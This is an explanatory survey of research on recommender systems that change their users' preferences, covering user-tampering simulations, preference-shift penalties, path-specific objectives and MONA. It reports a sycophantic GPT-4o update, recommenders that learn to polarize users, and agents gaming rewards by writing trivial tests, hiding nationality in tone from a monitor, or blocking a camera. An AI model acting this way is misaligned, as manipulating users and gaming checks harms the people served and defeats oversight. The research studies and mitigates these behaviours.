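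OpenAI used similar tests in April 2025 to choose an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one version stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company released it because of these positive signals, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The test clearly favoured a harmful version, but this is not evidence of steering, because users may have liked flattery all along. Selection was also not the only cause of the flattery, since OpenAI had used users' ratings in training.

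No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether A/B tests, searches over settings or model selection lead deployed systems to steer their users. A company could check by running an A/B test and then giving both groups of users the same reference recommender. If that recommender predicted the winning version's users better than the losing version's, the winning version probably did better partly because it changed its users or drove some of them away.

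## A recommender trained for long-term engagement

The recommenders on the simulated news site trained only on the current click, so they needed an outer loop to reward them for changing their readers. Reinforcement learning can reward this without an outer loop, because it trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole series of actions. A recommendation therefore gets credit for every later click it helps cause, and the credit is the same whether the videos were better chosen or the viewer's tastes changed.

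In symbols, the recommender maximizes the expected value of

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

where r_t is the reward at step t, usually a click or some other sign of engagement, and γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 the learner is myopic. At γ = 0.99, a click fifty steps ahead still counts for 0.6 of a click now.

A preference shift is a change in what users want, caused by what a system shows them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement gains from causing one only if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that this may happen because a site has more content for some tastes, or because a strong interest in a subject produces more engagement than a mild one. In their simulation, people with certain tastes also choose less randomly, so a recommender can serve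 them more reliably.

Whether a recommender gains by changing a user's preferences depends on how far ahead it plans. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos, so the first one yields a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further video at +100. The total reward is zero after two videos and positive from the third onward. They also prove a general version for a user with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is irreversible. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a recommender that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, however much reward it loses at first.

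*Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that many companies still train recommenders on short-term engagement, and describes a Spotify system that plans for months of listening. The system's designers' main hypothesis was that recommendations satisfy people in the long run by helping them form listening habits. Forming a habit is close to a preference shift, though many listeners presumably welcome it.

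### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studies user tampering, in which a recommender changes users' opinions in ways that increase its reward. The paper represents recommendation as a causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, chance events and rewards. One path in the graph leads from a recommendation through the user's opinions to later clicks. User tampering is "learnable" if a recommender can raise its expected reward through that path. A recommender "exploits" it if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions.

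A simulation tested whether a standard learner would exploit user tampering. It used a feed of 30 political posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user has a separate chance of clicking on a post from each source. A "strong left" user starts at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for each of the others. A "moderate left" user starts at 30% for left-wing posts, 25% for centrist posts and 10% for right-wing posts. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user starts at 40% for centrist posts and 20% for each of the others.

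Posts from the opposing side make users more partisan. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts the same way, and the centrist user doesn't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

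The recommender used Q-learning, as in the prisoner's dilemma test, but with almost full weight on future rewards. Its only inputs were the number of posts it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose basic Q-learning over the neural-network version common in industry because the basic form provably converges to the best policy.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases:

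1. In roughly the first quarter of the feed, it showed centrist and left-wing posts and so found out whom it was dealing with.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked.
3. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts to users who had become more left-wing.

The recommender treated right-wing users the same way, but with the political sides reversed. It showed the centrist user posts that matched that user's initial preferences, which suggests that it had learned which users it could influence. The same phases appeared with four new users who were not part of its training.

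The recommender can easily gain more clicks later than it gives up in the second phase. Suppose eight right-wing posts raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 40% to the ceiling of 75%. Each of those eight posts has a 10% chance of a click, where a left-wing post would have had at least 40%, so at the initial rates the recommender loses 2.4 clicks. Over the remaining 15 posts, the user clicks 5.25 more times than they would have at 40%.

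However, a much simpler recommender got about as much engagement. It picked sources at random for the first third of the feed and then stuck to whichever had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept converging on the manipulative policy although this milder one was nearly as good. A company in this simulated world would lose little by choosing the milder policy. That policy also influences users, since about a third of its random posts come from the opposing side.

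Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform. They built the polarizing effect into it, nothing else changes users' opinions, and users can't leave. The result shows that a learner can find and use such an effect where one exists, but not how strong the effect is among real people.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) uses a different model of opinion, in which a user's view moves toward posts close to it and away from distant ones, and dissatisfied users may leave. A neural network trained on clicks, with a penalty for losing a user, got a click rate of 0.60. A simple recommender that sampled categories for 25 posts and then repeated the most-clicked one got 0.61. The neural network left fewer users with extreme views, but it clustered views around two points, which increased the average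 distance between users.

The difference probably comes from what makes users click in each model. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends on how far the post is from the user's opinion, not on how extreme or strongly held that opinion is. Moderates are therefore about as easy to serve as extremists, so the recommender gains little by changing anyone's opinion. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, polarized users click more.

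Sparr also trained a recommender that earned rewards only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts. It drove most users towards the extremes, and its click rate was still 0.59. A platform owner who wanted to polarize this population could do so and lose almost no clicks.

### Penalizing preference shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that companies, before deploying a recommender, estimate how it would change people and train it to avoid causing changes that look suspicious. They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly.

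The simulation represents a user's tastes and each item of content as directions on a circle. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Users start with tastes around 130°. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices slightly less random around 80° and much less random around 270°. When a feed is half content that users love and half content that they hate, users at 80° pick what they love 88% of the time, and users at 270° more than 99.9% of the time.

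Users' tastes change at every step of the simulation, which adapts an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues. Users drift towards tastes that they expect their next feed to satisfy, and they expect that feed to resemble the most common items in the current one. A recommender can therefore shift users' tastes towards a type of item by filling their feeds with it.

Training the recommender for long-term engagement moved users' preferences into one small region, far from where they had started, and raised total engagement from 5.71 under a myopic recommender to 7.49. When Carroll and colleagues valued the recommended items by users' initial preferences instead, the total fell from 1.99 to −0.08. For example, a person with tastes at 130° would rate content at 270° at −0.77.

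To prevent this, they changed the objective to

Σ_t E[ r_t(u_t) + ν₁ r_t(u_0) + ν₂ r_t(u_t^rnd) ]

Here r_t(u) is the engagement that the item chosen at step t would get from someone with tastes u. The user's actual tastes are u_0 at the start and u_t at step t. The last term uses u_t^rnd, the tastes the same user would have had by step t if the recommendations had been random. Carroll and colleagues call these "natural" preferences. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two baselines count, and in the experiment all three terms counted equally.

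The formula is equivalent to engagement with two penalties, though it contains no minus sign. Each penalty is the engagement of the user as they are now, minus the engagement a baseline version of them would have shown. Subtracting one third of each penalty from engagement gives one third of the sum above.

So the objective penalizes content that appeals to the changed user but not to the baseline versions, rather than change itself. Suppose a user would naturally have drifted from 130° to 80°. If the recommender moves them to 270° and serves content there, the three terms are 1, −0.77 and −0.98, totaling −0.75. If it lets them drift to 80° and serves content there, the terms are 1, 0.64 and 1, totaling 2.64.

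| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the penalty, the long-term recommender kept its users much closer to both baselines. Since it was trained on these same measures, its high scores show that the training works but are only indirect evidence that users are better off. Engagement was 30% lower than for the unpenalized long-term recommender, a loss larger than the gain from planning ahead. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that switched to reinforcement learning to raise engagement would probably disagree.

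### Choosing the baseline

The penalty depends on what counts as no influence, and both baselines are open to challenge. Kasirzadeh and Evans object to rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of the user's initial tastes. A user who became interested in politics on their own would still rarely get political content, because the model would be out of date. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the initial baseline very crude, and warn that a recommender trained on it alone would have an incentive to keep people's tastes static. They added the natural baseline because people's tastes also change without the recommender's influence.

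Ideally, that baseline would describe how users' tastes would develop if they could see everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody can collect such data, so random recommendations stand in for it. But a random feed influences people too. If 70% of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, about 70% of a random feed will be too, and any taste for gossip that people acquire from it will count as natural. The simulation avoids this problem by spreading content evenly around the circle.

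Carroll and colleagues reply that their list of safe changes is deliberately cautious and incomplete. A large departure from it is a reason to investigate a recommender, and using two baselines reduces reliance on either imperfect one.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using a recommender, his initial preferences favour conspiracy videos. A recommender that serves those preferences will keep him a conspiracy theorist, and draw him back if he loses interest.

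Either baseline can also reward steering. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. If left alone, he would keep the ambition without ever pursuing it, so his initial and natural preferences both favour becoming a poet. An assistant that tries to satisfy either set of preferences will persuade him to become one, and he will be miserable.

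Stricter standards rule this out, along with nearly everything else. One requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examined, only doing nothing met this standard. Another allows influence if every version of the user that could come about would be at least as well off, by its own judgment, as without the system. Bob's two selves disagree about conspiracy videos, so this standard also rules out any action by the system.

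They compared eight objectives and found that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. They remain hopeful because people help their friends acceptably without a theory of whether the friends' present or future preferences count. Removing the incentive to influence people from training, instead of penalizing its effects, doesn't avoid the problem either if the method uses natural preferences as its standard.

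### When the user model is wrong

The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users, and the scores used the true rules for how those users changed. A real company doesn't know these rules, and experimenting with a manipulative recommender on its customers would be harmful. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to stand in for the users. They used 10,000 histories of ten choices each, holding back a quarter for testing. The histories recorded only what each user was offered and what they chose, which a platform would know.

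The network estimates a user's current tastes, and a fixed rule converts those tastes into the chance of choosing each item. Training adjusts the estimates until they predict the recorded choices. The network can then simulate a user's responses to a recommender that nobody has deployed.

Recommenders trained against this stand-in behaved much like the others when tested on the true simulated users. Adding the penalty lowered engagement from 6.40 to 5.48 and raised value, measured by users' initial preferences, from −1.24 to 5.61.

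The stand-in was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated the value of the original long-term recommender at 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural preferences, but the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. Its estimates for the penalized recommender were slightly too low. It still ranked the two correctly, as Carroll and colleagues stress. But a company that used the estimates to decide whether a single recommender was safe would have seen a positive value for one that users would have rejected by their initial preferences.

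The data may be one cause. The histories came from recommenders that chose feeds largely at random, which means few users in them can have been pushed steadily in one direction. Real platforms that have never shown anyone random content may instead have little evidence of how tastes develop under it.

The method also needs the rule that connects tastes to choices. Carroll and colleagues found that using a moderately wrong rule did little harm to the estimates, while a more seriously wrong one made them worse. They suggest comparing rules on real data by how well each predicts the observed choices. They don't claim that the results will carry over to real people, whose tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world. They also set up the simulation so that a recommender trained for long-term engagement would manipulate its users.

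### Myopic recommenders also change people

Even if planning ahead creates the incentive, a company may not avoid shifting its users just by using a recommender that doesn't plan ahead. In the simulation, the myopic recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-term one, but less far. The penalty improved the myopic recommender on all three measures, though Carroll and colleagues found its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because it optimized the penalized objective one step at a time.

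A user's preferences can drift even when the recommender does no planning. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, by researchers at Facebook, considers users who become more interested in whatever they see. It proves that, under mild assumptions, there is no stable point where recommendations stop changing the user's preferences, so repeated exposure to a category can keep strengthening interest in it. In simulations with synthetic and real data sets, which Facebook (2021) summarized, items similar to a user's early favourites became increasingly likely to appear, and items the user hadn't initially liked became less likely to appear.

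A short horizon can even create an incentive to influence people. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes trust over time, so a recommender trained only on immediate clicks will favor it, while one that plans ahead may learn to avoid it. According to the 2024 study, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon stops a recommender from learning forms of influence that take many steps or are rewarded late, but it also prevents the recommender from accounting for delayed harms. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

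### Later work and real data

The simulated users so far couldn't decide to protect themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) gives them that ability. Suppose a user starts with opinion x_0 and the platform keeps recommending content at u_0, on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). A user who always clicks ends up at

ηx_0 + (1 − η)u_0

where η is the weight of the initial opinion. With η = 0.4, a firm opponent who sees only favourable articles ends up at 0.2, mildly in favour. Users who click less and less often return to their initial opinion in the long run, and those who adapt their clicking to their own drift can keep it within a chosen limit. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, extends this to social networks, and finds that a user who adapts can limit the drift better than one with a fixed habit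 even when everyone else stays passive. Both analyses assume that people notice their opinions moving, which is hard to do when the change is gradual.

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues at Cornell and Meta looked for recommendations that balance clicks against users' tendency to consume harmful content, when the recommendations themselves can change that tendency. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), their policies did better than the alternatives on both measures in a movie simulation that started from real data. The simulated users were partly synthetic, so the test doesn't establish how real viewers' tastes would have changed.

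Industry has moved further towards long-term objectives. *RecoMind* (2025) describes switching existing systems to reinforcement learning as costly and risky. It makes the switch easier by starting from the model already in use and training in a simulated environment. In principle, a company could add preference penalties to such a simulator if the simulator modelled how tastes change.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that gives extra weight to recommendations that lead to deeper sessions or to people using the site for something beyond their established interests. In live A/B tests, these rewards improved engagement and retention, and Pinterest has deployed them across several parts of its site. Someone who comes to Pinterest for recipes and takes up gardening may be glad of the new interest.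 But retention would also rise if the new interest were merely easier to supply with recommendations, and these measures can't distinguish the two cases.

An experiment at Netflix suggests how a company could begin to find out whether its recommender changes users' tastes. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports that for five weeks the company randomly showed certain categories more often to some users than to others, with about a million people in each group. The experiment measured how this affected what people chose, but not what they wanted. As with an A/B test, giving every group the same recommender afterwards would help to show whether their tastes had shifted.

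## A recommender trained to ignore its effect on opinions

A penalty on preference shift lowers a recommender's reward when it changes people's preferences. Engineers can instead calculate the reward so that changing people's opinions doesn't increase it. To do that, they have to know every route by which a recommendation affects the reward, and a causal influence diagram shows those routes.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

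Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw these diagrams with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes add up to its reward, and the remaining nodes describe everything else that matters. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. A small diagram for a recommender has two routes from the decision to the reward:

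- post shown → clicks
- post shown → user's opinion → clicks

Some invented numbers show what each route contributes. The recommender shows a politically moderate user either a gardening post or an outrage post, then the same ten posts in either case. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on the gardening post and a 30% chance of clicking on the outrage post. The gardening post doesn't change opinions, but the outrage post turns 60% of moderates into partisans. Moderates click on an average of four of the ten later posts, and partisans click on seven. The gardening post therefore leads to an average of 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 clicks and the outrage post to 0.3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.1, so a recommender trained on total clicks will show the outrage post.

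Everitt and colleagues use the term instrumental control incentive for what an agent gains by influencing a variable on the way to its reward. To test for one, take the best decision and its expected reward. Then keep the decision but give the variable the value it would have had after some other decision. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal way of deciding, some alternative decision d gives

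E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward and X_d is the value X would have had after d. In the example, a user who saw the outrage post but kept the opinions they would have had after the gardening post would make 0.3 + 4 = 4.3 clicks instead of 6.1. The missing 1.8 clicks are what the recommender gains through the user's opinion.

Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The test needs no numbers, but it can't show how strong the incentive is, or whether it exists in a particular case. For example, if partisans and moderates clicked equally often, there would be no incentive, but the diagram would have the same arrows.

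The test also excludes things an agent would benefit from but cannot bring about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always do better if its opponent resigned at once. Similarly, the recommender would get more clicks if a user's opinions had been partisan before they opened the site, but no arrow in the diagram leads from its decision to those opinions.

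Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Posts still affect opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the original user would have clicked on, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered only that post.

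### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a general method they call a path-specific objective. It is meant for "delicate" variables, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Opinions are an example, since people disagree about which ones are better, and it may be unethical for a company to rank them in code. A market price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid manipulating it.

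The method has four steps:

1. Decide which variables are delicate.
2. Choose a default behaviour, and estimate how the delicate variables would have developed under it.
3. For each action the agent could take, calculate the reward with the delicate variables held at those default values and everything else responding to the action as usual.
4. Train the agent on that reward.

Ordinary training maximizes the expected value of R(a, Z_a), where R is the reward and Z_a is the user's opinion after action a. Training with a path-specific objective maximizes the expected value of R(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the user's opinion after the default action ā. The second argument no longer depends on a, so the agent can't raise its reward by changing the user's opinion. Similarly, the stop-gradient kept a forecaster from gaining by changing an event's probability, because it treated that probability as fixed.

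In the invented example, suppose the default is that the user stays moderate:

| Post | Clicks on the post | Later clicks | Ordinary reward | Later clicks with opinion held | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Outrage | 0.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 4 | 4.3 |

Holding the opinion fixed reverses the ranking, and the recommender shows the gardening post.

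Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to estimate the default values. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate variable would develop under a policy the designers trust. If the designers can't simulate that, they can assume a rule for how the variable tends to change on its own, or hold it at its current value. In each case, the default values must not depend on the action under consideration, or the incentive comes back.

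The default hardly matters in the example. If the trusted policy picked one of the two posts at random, 30% of users would become partisan and later clicks would average 4.9. These figures would be the same for both posts, so the gardening post would still win by 0.2. The default matters when an action suits some opinions better than others. Suppose the recommender also had to choose the later posts in advance, and could pick either a mixed set that gets four clicks from anyone or a partisan set that gets seven from partisans and two from moderates. It would pick the partisan set under any default that makes more than 40% of users partisan. The method therefore requires deciding what people would have wanted without the system, which is difficult.

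### A blocked path and a news site

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. If the designers had thought to subtract 11 for the push, the agent would score −1 for doing this.

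The path-specific agent calculated its reward as if the person always stayed on the path. Pushing the person could not clear the way in that calculation, so the agent took the long route and earned 1. In another version, the agent acted at random one time in ten and sometimes pushed the person off the path by accident. When this happened, it took the short route, because it still observed the person's actual position. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the deduction for pushing.

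Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, and it is for many variables. It is less reassuring for opinions, because a recommender that happened to make a user more partisan would then serve partisan posts, which would now suit that user.

The other simulation was the news site on which an outer loop had copied the most successful recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as ordinary, reasoning that a site may fairly win loyalty by serving people well. They then changed the outer loop's ranking score to measure how well each recommender would have done if readers' interests had followed a default course. They tried three defaults: interests never changed, interests developed as they would have under random recommendations, or each reader's interest in their favourite subject grew slightly at every step.

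Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation default reducing it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed as much as before, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and caused more drift. In this simulation, an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same subject, which strengthens their interest in it. This helps explain why swapping failed on this site in the original study.

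But users' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, as they did even with a completely random recommender, so removing the incentive was not enough to prevent drift on this site.

### Influence that remains

The same problem arises if we change the invented example slightly, so that the user has a 60% chance of clicking on the outrage post. With opinions held fixed, that post earns 0.6 + 4 = 4.6, against 4.5 for gardening. The recommender shows it purely because it is popular, and 60% of moderates still become partisans. Farquhar and colleagues worry particularly about this case, where the content that best fits a person's present views would also radicalize them.

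Later definitions cover such side effects. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds the "impact incentive", which is present when an agent tends to influence a variable, whether or not it gains by doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also use a broader notion than Everitt and colleagues. They imagine an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible, and count the changes its behaviour may cause in people as an incentive to influence, although the agent gains nothing from them. These definitions are better for identifying harm, but they don't come with an equally simple fix, since cutting the path from opinions to reward doesn't prevent side effects.

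*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit the change itself. It bounds how far and how fast a person's preferences may be expected to diverge from how they would develop under a baseline policy. Where nobody can observe the preferences, it compares the choices people would make in a fixed situation. This bound would catch the popular outrage post. It also makes the choice of baseline matter more, and the paper accepts that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

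Designers also have to know the causal graph. Everitt and colleagues note that some of it follows from the design, because engineers decide what the agent observes and what it is rewarded for. But the design doesn't determine how posts affect opinions, and designers could miss an incentive if they leave an arrow out of the graph. Even with the right graph, experiments generally can't measure a path-specific reward over more than one step. A post that keeps someone on the site affects both their later clicks and their later opinions, and no experiment can allow one effect while blocking the other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate the reward in a simulator, so a real platform using their method would have to trust a model of its users.

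The method also needs a clean division between delicate and ordinary variables. On the news site, loyalty was treated as an ordinary variable, so a recommender could still gain by driving away the readers it predicted badly. Making loyalty delicate as well would have removed the reward for keeping readers by serving them well.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, found a subtler problem with this division. In their example, the maker of a mobile game wants to sell weapons and chooses opponents for new players. A longsword and a flashy, expensive mace are equally effective, and players know it. But a new player who loses to a skilled opponent using the mace comes to overrate it and buys it. The designers declare the player's ranking of the weapons delicate and hold it at its original value, expecting this to remove the matchmaking system's incentive to choose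 that opponent.

However, a player who watches a mace in use also learns how to fight with one. Every player in the data who overrates the mace has also learned to use it, so the data don't show which of the two leads to the purchase. If the system's model attributes the purchase to skill, the system will still choose the opponent with the mace when the ranking is held fixed. More data might include a few players who learned to use the mace without overrating it, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks. The artist's behaviour then determines how the system treats everyone.

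The method works in their example if the flashy weapon is another sword, because both opponents then teach the player the same skill. Problems arise when other variables carry the same information as the delicate one. Holding those fixed too would help, but a commenter on the post warns that each additional fixed variable leaves the system less able to pursue its goal. The commenter also doubts that a recommender platform can separate a user's original opinions from the influenced ones. Training only on the first post each user sees would separate them, but would discard most of the data.

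### Letting people judge the long term

A different method blocks every long route to the reward, so it needs neither a causal graph nor a list of delicate variables. *MONA*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, tested it under the name myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent gets no credit for later rewards, and trains at each step only on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer can be a person or a model of a person's judgments, but must give the estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, provided that each step looks sensible to the overseer.

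In the diagram, arrows still lead from the action to the immediate reward and the approval, but no path leads from it to later rewards any longer. *MONA* proves that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. The agent does have such an incentive on the approval, so it may learn to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. The recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case, in which a frozen model of the user gives the approval and the immediate reward is zero.

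The two methods can treat the popular outrage post differently. A path-specific objective selects it because it wins on clicks alone. Under myopic training with approval, the outrage post's immediate reward is 0.6 and the other post's is 0.5, so an overseer who foresees the effect on opinions can block the outrage post by rating it worse by more than 0.1. An overseer who doesn't foresee the effect will let the post through. Approval can stop side effects that people recognize, whereas a path-specific objective can remove the system's gain from an effect nobody on the staff has thought of, as long as that effect passes through a variable they named.

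*MONA* used three test settings, each designed so that an agent could cheat by using an early step to prepare for a later one:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any code would pass. It earned more measured reward than the model trained with *MONA*, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
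- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always matched the right answer and cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and used that tone to decide. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never objected. With *MONA*, the model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
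- In a simple grid game, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and scored twice. With *MONA* it scored once, as intended.

In both language-model tests, the two methods received exactly the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back each one assigned credit for a reward. The tests were small, with only two steps, and the researchers had told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first so that there was something to improve.

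The loan test also showed how the protection can fail. The researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the result from a frozen model that finished the task. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model detected it. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, adds that even a very accurate forecast of the outcome, for example from a prediction market, would bring the incentive back. This is a problem for a recommender company, because its obvious source of long-term approval is data on which users came back. An approval score fitted closely to those data would reward any influence that made people return, including influence that the company's reviewers would reject.

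The same post reports that the method did more than keep an agent from discovering how to cheat. When the researchers began training in the grid game with an agent that already blocked the camera, the method made it stop.

### The cost in performance

An agent trained this way can't learn a strategy whose value shows up only in results nobody expected. *MONA* gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts and turned out to be brilliant. A recommender would similarly miss some unlikely suggestions that start a lasting interest. A path-specific objective would be less restrictive, because the recommender could still plan ahead through everything except the user's opinions.

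Designers can recover some performance by giving each action credit for rewards that arrive a few steps later. In the grid game, a longer horizon helped when the overseer's estimates were noisy, but if it was too long the agent blocked the camera again. Even with very noisy estimates, the agent behaved as the designers intended at an intermediate horizon. They could find that horizon easily in a game where they could see the cheating. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using the method on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

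A real overseer would have learned from limited data, but none of these tests used one that had. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested such an overseer in the grid game. In the original neural-network runs, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two classifiers trained on sampled moves, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

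Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and thinks it mostly hadn't finished learning. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn to exploit its overseer's mistakes, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

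## Platforms observed in the field

In the simulations so far, researchers decided in advance how people would react to a recommender. Nobody knows this for a real platform, and three claims need separate evidence:

- The algorithm changes what people do, think or want.
- The change makes people easier to predict or serve.
- Training favoured the algorithm because it causes that change.

Field experiments clearly show that algorithms change behaviour, and a few show small changes in opinion. They provide much less evidence about whether the changed people are easier to predict or serve, and hardly any about what the algorithms were trained to achieve.

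### Measuring the power to change people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a measure of how far a firm can change people by changing its algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- U is the set of participants, such as a video site's viewers or the people who make its videos.
- F is the set of algorithms that the firm could deploy.
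- z(u) is participant u's data now, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm deployed f.
- dist is a chosen measure of the distance between the two. For minutes of viewing, it could be the difference in minutes.
- E averages over chance, and the sum divided by |U| averages over participants.
- sup picks out the algorithm that would change people most (strictly, the least upper bound).

Most field experiments report average effects, in which opposite changes cancel out, so a null result doesn't show that a platform has no power over its users. Suppose a new ranking would make half of a platform's users watch ten more minutes of political video a day and the other half ten fewer. Average viewing wouldn't change, but the platform's performative power would be at least ten minutes, because the formula averages the size of each person's change.

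An investigator can apply the formula without knowing the firm's goals, prices or competitors. Measuring the effect of any one change the firm could make gives a lower bound on P. For example, Hardt and colleagues used an earlier estimate that an advertisement gets 0.48 more clicks per 100 displays in the top position than in the one below. This increase, 21% of the lower position's click rate, is a lower bound on the search company's power over clicks on advertisements.

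The measure also limits what a firm can gain by steering. Let θ_fit be the model that best fits data from some earlier model, and θ_O the optimal model. Then

PR(θ_fit) ≤ PR(θ_O) + 4·L·P

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a participant's data. Each model the firm could deploy produces data within P of today's, so any two produce data within 2P of each other. A firm that relies on old data therefore misjudges a candidate's loss by at most 2LP, and comparing two candidates doubles the possible error. If P is zero, the firm can do no better than fit its current data.

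A high P means a platform can steer people, but not necessarily that it gains by doing so, because people can change a great deal without becoming easier to predict.

The participants can also be a platform's suppliers. In a hypothetical example from Hardt and colleagues, a video platform rewards creators for being consistent. Creators then make their videos more alike, which makes each new video's popularity easier to predict. All three claims would be true of this example if the platform had chosen the reward for that purpose.

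How much creators would change for a platform depends on their alternatives. In a simplified market model, people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision only if the change costs less than they gain. Suppose a creator would earn $100 from being recommended, or $70 on another site that demands no changes. The creator will spend at most $30 on adapting. Without the other site, the limit is $100, which is why a monopoly has the most power. Personalization increases a platform's power further. If the platform sets one minimum video length for everyone, creators below it will adapt only if the change is within their limit, and many will spend well under that limit. If it sets a separate minimum for each creator, the platform can push all of them to their limits.

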